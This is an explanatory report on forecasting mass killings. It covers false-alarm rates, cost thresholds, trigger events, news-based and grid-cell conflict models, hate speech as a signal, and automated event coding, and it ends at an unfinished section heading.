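A well-calibrated model can still produce many false alarms. Suppose it gives ten countries a 10 percent risk each, and a mass killing begins in one of them. The forecasts were right, but an official who flagged all ten would have nine false alarms. Better calibration would not remove any of them, because they come from flagging countries at 10 percent risk.

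Even the top-ranked countries on current lists will probably see no new mass killing. Landau explains in *How to Use The Early Warning Project's Statistical Risk Assessment* that "high" risk is relative. Afghanistan, which ranked first in the 2023–24 edition, had an estimated risk of 6.5 percent, or about 1 in 15. A 10 percent threshold would have flagged no country that year, but would have flagged Chad, Sudan, Myanmar and Pakistan a year later.

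The Early Warning Project flags countries by rank instead, so its list always has 30 countries, regardless of how high the risk is worldwide. That keeps the workload predictable, but the level of risk among flagged countries varies a great deal. In the 2024–25 edition, 18 of the 30 high-risk countries had an estimated risk below 5 percent.

### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

In *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, Ulfelder (2011) imagined a world of 150 countries in which five civil wars break out each year. A model that correctly classifies 80 percent of the countries with onsets and 80 percent of those without, roughly the state of the art for political instability at the time, would flag four of the five onsets. It would also flag 29 of the 145 quiet countries, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be correct. At 95 percent accuracy, which Ulfelder did not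 expect anyone to reach soon, the model would flag about 12 countries, and seven of those alarms would still be false.

Mass killing is rarer than civil war, so if a model were equally accurate at predicting both, a larger share of its mass killing alarms would be false. With two onsets among 168 countries each year, a model that was right about 95 percent of the countries with an onset and 95 percent of those without would average 1.9 correct alarms and about eight false alarms a year.

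Lowering the alarm threshold catches more onsets but also flags more countries where no atrocities begin. In *Predicting Local Violence*, Blair, Blattman and Hartman accepted more false alarms to catch more violence when they forecast communal, extrajudicial and criminal violence in Liberia. Their model predicted up to 88 percent of the violence in 2012, but its overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 percent. To catch more onsets without adding false alarms, an AI monitor would have to supply better information.

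The false-positive rate is the share of quiet cases that a system flags, or 1 minus specificity. *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* (Mueller and Rauh, 2016) describes it as the share of warnings that did not come true, which is a different and usually much larger number. The paper's news-based model caught almost 90 percent of civil wars a year ahead with a false-positive rate of 20 percent. Because civil wars begin in only about 2 percent of country-years, the model issued about 12 warnings for each correct one. About 92 percent of its warnings were therefore wrong, not the 20 percent that the paper's description would imply.

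### A yearly list and a monthly monitor

The same arithmetic applies to the Early Warning Project's top 30 countries. If two mass killings begin each year, two-thirds of them in listed countries, the list has about 1.3 hits and 29 false alarms a year, so about 4 percent of its flags are correct. The list has more hits over the full two-year forecast period, because more mass killings have time to begin.

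Now add an AI monitor that reads the news and decides once a month, for every country, whether a mass killing is about to begin. Suppose it has 90 percent recall and 95 percent specificity. These figures are hypothetical, and they are generous compared with Mueller and Rauh's civil war model. Over a year the monitor makes 168 × 12 = 2,016 decisions, one per country-month. Two of those country-months come just before an onset and 2,014 do not:

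$$\text{hits} = 0.90 \times 2 = 1.8 \qquad \text{false alarms} = 0.05 \times 2{,}014 \approx 101$$

The monitor catches more onsets than the list does, but fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. If it watches only the 30 high-risk countries, it misses any onset elsewhere. It then makes 360 decisions a year, catches about 1.2 of the 1.33 onsets in those countries, and raises about 18 false alarms, so about 6 percent of its alarms are correct.

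How low would the false-positive rate have to be for half of all alarms to be correct? Let $\pi$ be the share of country-months that precede an onset, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision is one half when the two terms in the denominator are equal, which gives

$$f = \frac{r\pi}{1-\pi}$$

For the whole world, $f$ is 1.8 / 2,014, or about 0.09 percent, so the monitor could wrongly flag only one quiet country-month in about 1,100. For the 30 high-risk countries, $f$ is 1.2 / 358.7, or about 0.33 percent, so the monitor could wrongly flag only one in about 300. The assumed rate of 5 percent is 56 times too high for the worldwide monitor and 15 times too high for the narrower one.

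A less ambitious goal would be to match the list's 29 false alarms a year. A worldwide monitor could do that with a false-positive rate of about 1.4 percent. If its recall stayed at 90 percent, it would catch more onsets than the list without adding false alarms.

All these figures use a strict rule that counts only one month per onset as the right time for an alarm. In a later study of news-based forecasts, Mueller and Rauh found that estimated risk in Tunisia and Cameroon was above their alarm threshold for long periods before violence broke out. Counted month by month, those alarms were false, but someone who acted on them might have had time to help. But a more lenient rule hardly reduces the number of false alarms. Accepting any alarm in the six months before an onset removes ten of the 2,014 quiet country-months and still leaves about 100 false alarms.

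The arithmetic also assumes the same error rates in every country and counts each monthly alarm separately. If the false alarms fell at random, about 76 quiet countries would have at least one during the year. The same number of false alarms could instead come from just eight countries flagged every month, which would be much easier for a small team to handle.

The result also depends on how many mass killings begin each year and how often the monitor makes a decision. If four began in a year instead of two, hits would double and false alarms would barely change. If the monitor made a decision every week with the same 5 percent false-positive rate, it would raise about 437 false alarms a year. Any report of a monitor's specificity therefore needs to include how often it makes a decision.

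### Combining the list and the monitor

An analyst who has both a list and a monitor can raise an alarm when either one flags a country, or only when both do. Medical researchers face the same choice with pairs of diagnostic tests. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the first rule "believe the positive" and the second "believe the negative". The table applies both rules to the hypothetical monitor, assuming that its error rates are the same for countries on and off the list.

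| Rule | Hits a year | Missed onsets | False alarms a year | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List alone | 1.3 | 0.7 | 29 | 22 |
| Monitor alone, worldwide | 1.8 | 0.2 | 101 | 56 |
| Either | 1.9 | 0.1 | 111 | 58 |
| Both | 1.2 | 0.8 | 18 | 15 |

The "either" rule keeps the 30 list flags and adds the monitor's alarms in the other 138 countries. Those alarms add 0.6 hits and 83 false alarms. The "both" rule loses a tenth of the list's hits but removes more than a third of its false alarms. It cannot catch an onset in a country not on the list, however good the monitor is.

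The "both" rule reduces analysts' work by more than the table shows, because a list flag lasts all year while a monitor alarm lasts a month. Watching 30 countries all year takes 360 country-months. Under the "both" rule, analysts would concentrate on about 19 country-months and still catch nine in ten of the onsets in listed countries. This is the strongest argument for adding a monitor when a team can't follow 30 countries closely.

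How many false alarms a monitor adds depends heavily on which countries it wrongly flags. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second catches more of the cases the first caught and fewer of those it missed. A monitor that reads international news may well behave this way, because the most alarming news tends to come from countries already on the list.

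Under the "both" rule, the overlap between the monitor and the list has little effect on hits. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives a rule that when two tests must both be positive, their combined recall is at least the sum of their recalls minus 1. Here that minimum is 57 percent, or 1.1 hits a year, and the maximum is 1.3 hits. False alarms could range from none, if all the monitor's false alarms fell outside the list, to about 100, if they all fell on listed countries. If half fell on listed countries, there would be about 50, and only one alarm in 43 would be correct. An evaluator should therefore measure the monitor's false-positive rate separately for the high-risk countries, since a worldwide figure could hide a much higher rate there.

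### The cost rule

Whether 15 or 58 false alarms per hit is too many depends on what an alarm leads people to do. Let $C$ be the cost of acting when no killing was coming, and $B$ the net loss avoided by acting in time when one was. If the probability of an onset is $p$, acting gains $B$ with probability $p$ and loses $C$ with probability $1-p$. Acting is worthwhile when the expected gain is positive:

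$$pB - (1-p)C > 0 \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+B}$$

The rule comes from research on when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of needless treatment. They add that doctors have not used it widely.

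At a threshold of 5 percent, $C/(C+B) = 0.05$, so $B$ is 19 times $C$. An official who chooses this threshold implicitly accepts up to 19 needless actions for each timely one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* applies the same reasoning to patients. A man who would have a biopsy if his cancer risk were at least 20 percent, but not if it were lower, considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

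The same rule applies to a whole set of alarms. Acting on all of them is worthwhile if $B/C$ is greater than the number of false alarms per hit. With a ratio of 19, only the "both" rule in the table meets this condition. The list alone narrowly fails, and the worldwide monitor fails by a wide margin. Adding the monitor's alarms outside the list produces 138 false alarms for each extra hit. That would be far too many if every alarm sent peacekeepers. If an alarm only led an analyst to spend an afternoon reading about a country, 138 afternoons might be well worth spending for an early warning of a thousand deaths. So the same monitor could reasonably have a low threshold for a desk review and a much higher one for anything expensive.

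Applying the rule requires well-calibrated probabilities. The Early Warning Project's average estimate is well below the historical onset rate, for reasons that are still unclear. If the estimates are too low by that much, a country with a published risk of about 2.9 percent would already have an actual risk of 5 percent.

### What false alarms cost in conflict prevention

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) included the cost of false alarms in a forecasting system. The system, which did not use a large language model, sorted the words of more than 4 million news articles into 30 topics, such as terrorism or trade, and combined the topics with each country's history of violence. It then predicted whether any deaths from armed conflict would occur in a peaceful country the following month. They tested its forecasts for 2005 to 2020, using only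 data available before each forecast.

One study assumed that an outbreak causes $100 billion of damage and that each month of intervention costs $1 billion, whether or not violence was coming. If interventions prevented one outbreak in four, total costs were lowest when policymakers acted on risks above 4.7 percent. If interventions prevented only one in 20, the best threshold rose to about 20 percent.

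The cost rule gives nearly the same thresholds. An intervention that works a quarter of the time saves $25 billion on average when an outbreak is coming, or $24 billion after its cost. With $C = 1$ and $B = 24$, the threshold is 1/25, or 4 percent. With the less effective intervention, $B$ is 4 and the threshold is 20 percent. Less effective interventions therefore justify fewer alarms, even if the forecasts are just as good.

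Violence broke out after about 3 percent of peaceful months, so intervening everywhere would have meant about 33 false alarms for each correct one. With the forecasts and the more effective policy, violence followed 16 percent of interventions. Mueller and Rauh concluded that this was accurate enough for the benefits of prevention to exceed its costs. The policy would have required about 25 interventions a month.

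Mass killings are about 30 times rarer, at two in 2,016 country-months. If the same costs applied to them, acting on every alarm from the hypothetical worldwide monitor would cost about $103 billion a year and prevent $45 billion of damage. Acting only when both the list and the monitor flagged a country would cost $19 billion and prevent $30 billion. These sums depend on the invented accuracy figures, but they show that a policy that saves money on common conflicts can lose money on rare mass killings unless the alarms are much more selective.

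Mueller, Rauh and colleagues extended the analysis to include the later wars that often follow a first one (*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, International Monetary Fund working paper, 2024). They argue that prevention requires accepting false warnings, and their simulation counts the cost of every intervention, even unnecessary ones. Each dollar spent on prevention in the simulation still returned $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, and as much as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence.

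The researchers calculated those returns by assuming that policies are 10 percent effective. They call this figure conservative, but it does not come from measuring any particular policy. They also valued a life at $900,000 and acknowledged that there is little data on what prevention costs. Neither study includes a monetary cost for lost trust, although recipients may start ignoring warnings after many false alarms.

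### Scoring a killing that did not happen

In 2014 Lesotho had a political crisis, with gunfire and what people described as a coup attempt. Mueller and Rauh's risk estimate rose above their threshold and stayed high for a long time. Their conflict data recorded no outbreak, so they count Lesotho as a false positive. The score alone can't show whether the crisis was never going to turn deadly or someone defused it.

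*Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* (Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues, 2017) shows that a model which correctly predicts what would happen to untreated patients will seem to overestimate risk once doctors treat some of them. The distortion is greatest when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Atrocity warnings are likewise meant to get governments to act where the risk is highest.

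However, prevention cannot explain most false alarms. If officials stopped a quarter of the mass killings that the top-30 list predicted, yearly hits would fall from 1.3 to 1.0 and measured recall from 67 to 60 percent, but yearly false alarms would rise only from 28.7 to 29. For 20 of those 29 to be prevented mass killings, mass killings would have to begin 11 times as often without prevention as they do now.

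The simplest correction is to leave out every country where somebody intervened. Pajouheshnia and colleagues found that this gives correct results only if treatment was random. Governments intervene where the danger looks greatest, so leaving those countries out would leave little evidence of how well the system performs in the most dangerous ones.

A second method, inverse probability weighting, is meant to correct this. The evaluator estimates how likely each country was to receive help, removes those that received it, and gives more weight to similar countries that did not. If three-quarters of countries in a certain kind of crisis receive a mediator, each one without a mediator counts four times. The method fails if every country above the threshold gets help, because no unhelped countries remain to represent them. It also fails if officials act on information that the evaluator does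 not have, such as secret intelligence. Pajouheshnia and colleagues tested the method on simulated groups of 1,000 patients, about 200 of whom would have had the outcome without treatment. At two onsets a year, collecting 200 mass killings would take a century.

With so few cases, an evaluator of atrocity warnings needs to record who acted after each alarm, when, and what they did, before the outcome is known. The evaluator can then calculate precision twice, first counting the alarms that led to serious intervention as false alarms, then counting them as prevented killings. If a list of 30 countries had one recorded onset and governments intervened seriously in four others, precision would be 3 percent by the first method and 17 percent by the second. The true figure lies somewhere in that range. Evidence of an attempt, such as orders to attack or a massacre with fewer than 1,000 deaths,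 can narrow the range. The Targeted Mass Killing dataset helps because it includes smaller episodes.

Lowering the model's probabilities to match the smaller number of killings would be a mistake. The cost rule uses the risk if nobody acts, and the adjusted model would understate that risk in the next country that receives no help. Good calibration after people start using a system isn't reassuring either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that, in medicine, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors begin to use it has not changed what happens to patients.

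## Choosing signals that show when violence is near

Structural models are better at identifying where a mass killing might begin than when. Valentino found that very few mass killings began outside the countries that the Political Instability Task Force's models rated as high risk. But most of the models' inputs, such as population and infant mortality, barely change from month to month, so the models could not show when the danger was greatest.

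A more recent paper, *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (Iacus, Qi and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It forecasts conflict deaths one to twelve months ahead. Slow-changing structural variables added little to its short-range forecasts once the model had data on recent violence and how it spread to neighbouring areas.

A signal helps with timing only if it is more common shortly before onsets than in comparable periods when no killing followed. The likelihood ratio is the first rate divided by the second. If a signal appears before 50 percent of onsets and in 10 percent of comparable periods, its ratio is 5. A signal that is always present has a ratio of 1 and doesn't help with timing, even though it appears before every onset.

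### Ten kinds of trigger

Valentino studied all 32 state-led mass killings on the task force's list that began in 1990 or later, looking for ten types of event:

- a new national leader
- the formation or a major political success of an opposition movement
- an election defeat for the incumbent
- protests, strikes or riots with at least 10,000 participants
- a first major attack on the authorities, or a coup attempt
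- a major escalation by an existing rebel group
- a sharp rise in an opposition group's military power
- a sharp fall in that power
- the outbreak of an international war
- defeat or stalemate in an international war

Some of these events make killing easier. When rebels lose a region, for example, the army can reach the civilians who supported them. Others give rulers a stronger motive to kill, as when a new opponent might remove them from power.

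For each mass killing, Valentino examined the 12 months before onset, the 12 months before that, and the fifth year before onset. Comparing different years in the same country holds most structural conditions constant. But a forecaster does not know which countries will have a mass killing, so the study also needed years that did not lead to one. Valentino drew ten country-years at random from the 20% of cases with the highest risk scores, excluding years just before or during a mass killing.

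The study counted every qualifying event, whether or not it was related to the killing. For example, a protest in Moscow in August 1994 counted as a trigger before the mass killing in Chechnya that December, although nothing links the two directly. This suits forecasting, because an analyst watching the protest could not have known whether it mattered.

The table shows how often the four most common types occurred. The last two columns are calculated from those frequencies, with the ten high-risk country-years as the comparison.

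| Event | Year before onset | Second year before | Fifth year before | Ten high-risk country-years | Likelihood ratio | A 5% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New national leader | 44% | 16% | 9% | 20% | 2.2 | 10% |
| First major attack or coup attempt | 50% | 25% | 6% | 10% | 5.0 | 21% |
| Opposition formed or had major success | 53% | 41% | 19% | 10% | 5.3 | 22% |
| Large protests, strikes or riots | 53% | 34% | 28% | 40% | 1.3 | 7% |

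Valentino's text gives 47 percent instead of 50 for first attacks and coups, which would lower the ratio to 4.7. The other six types were much rarer, and none occurred in the ten high-risk country-years, so they have no usable ratio.

A common cause of mass killings can be a poor signal that one is near. Protests were the most important immediate trigger in about a quarter of the mass killings, including those in Libya and Syria in 2011. But large protests also took place in four of the ten high-risk years that did not lead directly to a mass killing, so a new protest barely changes the estimated risk.

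### Updating a 5 percent risk

To combine a signal with a structural estimate, an analyst converts the estimated risk $p$ to odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio $L$, and converts back to a probability $p'$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If rebels launch their first major attack in a country with a 5 percent risk of an onset in the coming year, the odds of an onset rise fivefold to 5 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.26. This is a probability of about 21 percent.

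Among 1,000 country-years with a 5 percent risk, 50 lead to an onset. A first attack or coup attempt occurs before 25 of those onsets and in 95 of the other country-years. Flagging all 1,000 would produce 950 false alarms, or 19 per hit. Flagging only those with a first attack or coup attempt would produce 95, or about four per hit, but would miss half of the onsets. Where neither event occurs, the risk falls to 2.8 percent, which is still high enough to justify monitoring.

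The 21 percent applies to the whole following year, because Valentino recorded whether an event happened in the 12 months before an onset, not how many weeks before. An alarm based on these figures would have to stay on for a year. Some triggers would also leave almost no time to act. In Rwanda in 1994, the trigger was the change of leadership after attackers shot down the president's plane on 6 April, and the genocide was under way by the next day.

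### A ratio that rests on one country-year

The ratio of 5 depends on a comparison group of only ten high-risk country-years, one of which (10 percent) had a first attack or coup attempt. If two had, the ratio would have been 2.5 and the updated risk about 12 percent. If three had, the risk would have been about 8 percent.

One event in ten observations is compatible with a true frequency of 0.3 to 45 percent. At 45 percent, the ratio would be 1.1 and the signal would be nearly worthless. The ratio for opposition successes also rests on one country-year, so it has the same weakness. Valentino acknowledges that ten observations are probably too few for a confident estimate and calls the evidence suggestive.

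How useful these signals look also depends on the comparison period. First attacks and coup attempts were five times as common before onsets as in the ten high-risk years, but only twice as common as in the same countries a year earlier. For opposition successes, the ratio falls from 5.3 to 1.3. A signal with a ratio of 2 raises a 5 percent risk to 9.5 percent. Many of these countries were already in turmoil two years before the killing, so an analyst following one of them closely would probably learn less from each new event than the higher ratios suggest.

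Triggers also overlap, so their ratios cannot simply be multiplied. A successful coup counts both as a coup and as a new leader. Multiplying those two ratios, 5 and 2.2, would raise a 5 percent risk to 37 percent because of a single event. Including the ratio for an opposition success would raise it to 75 percent. Summing the frequencies of all ten types gives an average of about 2.7 types in the year before an onset, compared with 0.8 in the ten high-risk years, which shows how much triggers cluster.

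A structural estimate may already include some of the same triggers. The task force's model used coups, protests and armed conflict, and the Early Warning Project's model uses recent coup attempts. If a 5 percent estimate already accounts for a coup, multiplying it by the coup ratio counts the coup twice. Valentino suggested estimating the combined effect of structural factors and triggers in a single model with monthly data. The yearly figures would stay the same from month to month, so the monthly variation would come from leadership changes and coups.

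### Most triggers were already in the news

Valentino identified a main trigger for 29 of 32 mass killings and searched a news archive for reports of each one. In the other three cases, no event in the year before the onset met the study's criteria for a main trigger. The search found a report from within a week of the event for 27 of the 29 triggers. The two exceptions were an opposition group's formation or success in Nepal in 1995 and the first major rebel attacks in Darfur before the killing that began in 2003.

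Detection was therefore seldom the obstacle. A language model that read every available report could have added at most two triggers to the 27, and only if some outlet had covered them. A coup has the same likelihood ratio whether a person or a machine reads about it. However, Valentino already knew which countries and events to search for, while a monitor working in real time has to decide which reports matter before anyone knows what will follow.

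Kosovo shows how hard it can be to find signals that violence is near. The killing there began in March 1998, after rebel attacks on Serbian police. But the rebels had been attacking since 1996, and Valentino found no clear escalation that would explain why the government's response suddenly changed. A US envoy may have encouraged the Serbian government in February by calling the rebels terrorists. A language model could easily find such a remark, but it would also find similar remarks by diplomats about many other conflicts.

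A monitor that looks for smaller events will catch more triggers and raise more false alarms. Valentino first counted protests with as few as 200 participants, but these were so common in earlier years that they were less useful as a signal. Valentino therefore raised the minimum to 10,000. The higher threshold excluded the protests that set off mass killings in the Niger Delta in 1990 and in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 1993.

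AI might contribute more by coding the years that did not lead to mass killings. The task force's highest-risk fifth contains about 34 countries, so six years would provide roughly 200 comparison cases, minus any that did lead to mass killings. If 20 of 200 had a first attack or coup attempt, the frequency would still be 10 percent, but the uncertainty range would narrow to about 6 to 15 percent. If the frequency before onsets stayed at 50 percent, the updated risk would be between about 15 and 30 percent. People could also do this coding, but they would need far more time than Valentino spent on ten country-years.

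### The follow-up across all countries

*Visualization Techniques to Enhance Automated Event Extraction* (Henn, Sticha and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of Notre Dame project to find nine types of trigger from 1989 to 2017, both in countries with state-led mass killings and in comparison countries without them. According to Science Node's *Understanding mass killings*, the types included assassinations, cancelled or contested elections, changes in peace negotiations, and conflict spilling over from a neighbouring country, as well as the coups and protests that Valentino had studied.

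Henn and colleagues used software to sort news articles, and people checked the ones it flagged. They estimated that there could be as many as 1.8 million articles to sort for coups alone. Their software included BERT, a language model from 2018 that is far less capable than current ones.

The main results appeared four years later in *Triggers of State-Led Mass Killing* (Chesler and Verdeja, 2025), which tested seven possible triggers: government losses in battle, killings of civilians by rebels, conflict spillover, violent protests, nonviolent protests, attempted coups and successful coups. Chesler and Verdeja used event coincidence analysis, which counts how often one kind of event follows another within a set period and compares that count with what chance would produce.

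Heavy battlefield losses and successful coups had the strongest and most consistent effects on the risk of mass killings. Rebel killings, spillover and protests generally did not trigger them, although violent protests had a weak effect in autocracies. These findings support Valentino's on coups and protests, and they draw on a much larger set of comparison countries. They are not a direct check on the ratio of 5, because Valentino combined coup attempts with first rebel attacks.

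Chesler and Verdeja also found that triggers had stronger effects in autocracies and in countries where the rule of law was weak or political instability was already high. A coup in such a country should therefore raise the estimated risk more than a coup elsewhere. This is a reason to raise an alarm only when a country has both high structural risk and a recent trigger.

Even a strong trigger can produce mostly false alarms if it is much more common than mass killing. Coups and coup attempts occur in about 6.2 percent of country-years, or about ten countries a year, while mass killings begin in about two. If a coup or coup attempt came before every onset, four out of five coup alarms would still be false. Alarms based only on successful coups, which are rarer, should be more precise but would miss every mass killing that began without one.

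### News topics as a signal

A forecaster can measure how the news about a country changes instead of looking for particular events. The website conflictforecast.org does this every month for more than 170 countries. *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* (Mueller, Rauh and Seimon, 2024) explains the method, which uses more than five million articles from sources such as the BBC's monitoring service, the Associated Press and the *New York Times*.

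The researchers first sort the news into 15 topics, down from 30 in Mueller and Rauh's earlier system, using a topic model that groups words that tend to appear in the same articles. They then calculate each topic's share of the news about each country and combine it with the shares from earlier months, which count for less as they age. A month's news keeps 80 percent of its original weight after one month and about 11 percent after ten, so a single busy week doesn't dominate the forecast.

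The second step is a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides past cases into groups by factors such as recent violence and the share of news about the military. The researchers retrain the model as new data arrive and test it only on later periods.

The website publishes two versions, one that uses only the news and one that adds each country's history of violence. Among other outcomes, both forecast armed conflict, which the researchers define as at least 0.5 deaths per million inhabitants in a month. These deaths include fighters as well as civilians, so most of the events are not mass killings.

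Many of these outbreaks are easy to predict because countries that have recently had violence are likely to have more. The combined model can catch half of all outbreaks in the next 12 months with more than 80 percent of its alarms correct. Outbreaks are harder to predict in countries that have had five years of peace. When the model catches 20 percent of those outbreaks, only about 20 percent of its alarms are correct, which means about four false alarms for each correct one.

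News helps most in these difficult cases. The news-only model is less accurate overall, but it sometimes beats the combined model after long periods of peace. Mueller and colleagues explain that the combined model weights past violence so heavily that it reacts less to changes in the news.

The news-only model's greater sensitivity came with many more false predictions of change. In a separate test of whether violence would move to a higher or lower level over the next three months, it correctly classified 82 percent of escalations, compared with 71 percent for the combined model. But in the 21,344 cases where the level did not change, it was right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the combined model. It therefore caught about 150 more escalations but wrongly predicted a change, up or down, about 7,500 more times, or roughly 50 extra errors for each extra escalation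 caught.

The same accuracy would give lower precision for mass killings, which are rarer. Mueller and colleagues put the base rate in the difficult cases at a few percent. If it is 3 percent, their result implies a false-positive rate of about 2.5 percent. Mass killings begin in 1.4 percent of country-years, so a model with that false-positive rate and the same 20 percent recall would have a precision of about 10 percent.

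The forecasts' accuracy did not decline noticeably between 2010 and 2022, a period that included the Arab uprisings and the pandemic. The older instability model, by contrast, lost predictive power after 2004. Regular retraining may have helped the newer forecasts, though the two models predict different events.

A current language model could extract much more from an article than how much of it covers each of 15 topics. For example, it could identify who made a threat and whether that person commands troops. This extra detail may or may not improve forecasts. Walterskirchen (2026), in *Text as Data for Crisis-Early Warning*, compares the main text-analysis methods for predicting conflict and cautions that methods that succeed in other fields may not work for this task.

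### Monthly forecasts of violence against civilians

VIEWS is more relevant to atrocities because it has produced separate forecasts for one-sided violence, in which governments or armed groups deliberately kill civilians. It makes monthly forecasts up to three years ahead for whole countries and for grid cells about 55 kilometres across. A grid cell counts as violent if even one person dies, so the forecasts still cover much more than mass killing.

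*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (Von der Maase, 2025) compared the 2020 version of VIEWS with HydraNet, a neural network trained only on where and when past deaths occurred. The test covered African grid cells from 2016 to 2018. The table gives the results for one-sided violence, along with those of a simple benchmark that predicts no change.

| Measure | No change | VIEWS, 2020 version | HydraNet |
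|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (higher is better) | 0.06 | 0.138 | 0.162 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

Average precision summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold falls and the system catches more events. HydraNet's score of 0.162 means that about one alarm in six is correct, averaged across thresholds. That is about 30 times the score expected from random guessing, which is about 0.005 because violence occurs in only about 0.5 percent of monthly grid cells.

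VIEWS has the higher AUC and HydraNet the higher average precision, so the better system depends on how many places an analyst can check. VIEWS has a clearly better Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Giving every cell a 0.5 percent risk would score about 0.005, better than HydraNet's score. HydraNet's ranking may be useful, but its probabilities would need correction before anyone used them in a rule that weighs false alarms against missed violence.

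Violence against civilians was also the hardest type to predict consistently. HydraNet's accuracy declined steadily over longer forecast periods for battles between governments and rebels, but rose and fell erratically for violence against civilians. Von der Maase attributes this to sparse and irregular data. A system that uses only data on past deaths also has little evidence to draw on in areas that have been peaceful, where a warning would be most valuable.

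Forecasts can also put violence in the wrong place. *The geometry of conflict* (Schincariol 2026) maps forecasts for the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells reached that level, so at least 12 of the 19 were false alarms. Schincariol's own model, which looks for past conflicts that spread in a similar pattern, predicted eight such cells. This is a single example chosen to illustrate a problem, and it covers deaths in fighting that involved a government, not the deliberate killing of civilians.

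Iacus and colleagues also report beating the VIEWS baseline by a wide margin, especially for grid cells. Their model estimates the chance that deaths will exceed a chosen level, such as 25 in a country in a month, which is more useful for setting an alarm than a single predicted number. But better forecasts of total deaths may not mean better forecasts of new mass killings, because ongoing wars account for so many of the deaths. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025) adds that event data have biases, many of which come from relying on news media.

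### Hate speech as a warning

Hate speech is an appealing signal because leaders often have to persuade people to take part in mass violence or tolerate it. Susan Benesch uses the narrower term "dangerous speech" for expression that makes its audience more likely to commit or accept violence against another group. In Myanmar, for example, military officers used Facebook to spread false information and prepare the public for attacks on the Rohingya, according to Abdulshafi's essay in the collection by Zapata and colleagues.

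Scholars disagree about how much dangerous speech causes violence, but the political scientist Scott Straus, cited by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, argues that it can reveal what elites are thinking and whether they are prepared to promote violence. A sudden change in how a government's allies describe a minority could therefore be a useful signal even if the words don't cause anyone to act.

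The evidence that speech can predict timing is thin. The IGC's *Language and violence in Kenya* (2019) used commercial deep-learning software to measure the emotional tone of influential people's posts. Its model predicted increases and decreases in average deaths 50 to 150 days ahead, with almost 85 percent overall accuracy. That lead time is useful, but the accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how often deaths rose or fell. The study also predicted changes in deaths within one country, which is a different problem from finding the rare country where a mass killing is about to begin.

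In *Dangerous Speech as an Atrocity Early Warning Indicator*, Buerger and Benesch (2024) recommend training local civil society groups and embassy staff to recognise dangerous speech. They explain that a list of dangerous words would not work, because the same phrase can be harmless or inflammatory depending on who says it, to whom and in what circumstances. Unlike a keyword search, a language model can consider context, but it may lack the local knowledge needed to understand a phrase.

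The Early Warning Project leaves dangerous speech out of its statistical model because no suitable data cover nearly every country back to 1960. Participants in a 2021 seminar also named hate speech as a gap in the available data, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Sudikoff 2021 Rapporteurs Reports*. Social media cannot supply the missing data for earlier decades, and platforms delete some of the posts researchers would most want to count.

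A language model could score old broadcasts, newspapers and speeches for hateful content, but it would have to score those from quiet countries too. Researchers who study only the months before a genocide will find plenty of hateful speech but won't learn how often similar speech occurs without killing afterward. If hateful speech were as common in tense but quiet years as large protests were in Valentino's sample, its likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and a monitor that raised an alarm at every surge would add mostly false alarms.

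## Turning news and records into event data

Before forecasters can measure how often coups or massacres precede a mass killing, someone has to code the reports as event data. A coder reading an article about a raid might record the date, the village, the militia responsible, the farmers it attacked and the death toll. Valentino did this by hand for 32 mass killings. A monitor has to do it for thousands of articles a day, and any mistakes it makes end up in the data used for its forecasts.

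### Dictionaries, small models and human coders

Early automated systems matched the words in a news report against dictionaries of actors and actions. The best known are GDELT (Global Database of Events, Language and Tone) and ICEWS (Integrated Crisis Early Warning System). In 2016 the network scientist David Lazer and colleagues checked both systems' records of protests in Latin America. Singer reports in *Study: Using Big Data to monitor societal events shows promise* that only 21 percent of GDELT's records referred to real protests. Such software could mistake a candidate "protesting" a rival's comments for a street demonstration. ICEWS was more accurate but recorded some protests more than once.

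ICEWS stopped publishing data in April 2023. Its intended successor, POLECAT, uses trained classifiers and models that answer questions about a text. GDELT is still running.

ConfliBERT, released in 2022, is a small language model trained on text about conflict. It classifies text and picks out names hundreds of times faster than the general-purpose models of 2024. In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) compared it with a newer general model trained on the same records of terrorist attacks. ConfliBERT identified the type of attack with 79.3 percent accuracy and the general model with 75.5 percent. Nearly all of the gap came from rare types, such as hijackings, which both models handled poorly. In *Revamping ConfliBERT*, Osorio, one of the model's developers, calls the original design outdated and presents a second version that can read eight times as much text at once.

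The Armed Conflict Location & Event Data project (ACLED) relies on people to code events, with software helping them gather and tag articles. *Assessing Challenges* (Hart, 2025) describes a system that uses more than 3,000 sources in about 80 languages. Researchers who specialise in a region code the events, and then a regional manager and a global team check the results for consistency. Researchers often use ACLED's data as the standard for judging machine coding, but Hart, who runs ACLED's data collection, acknowledges that the method is slow and expensive.

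### Collecting sources

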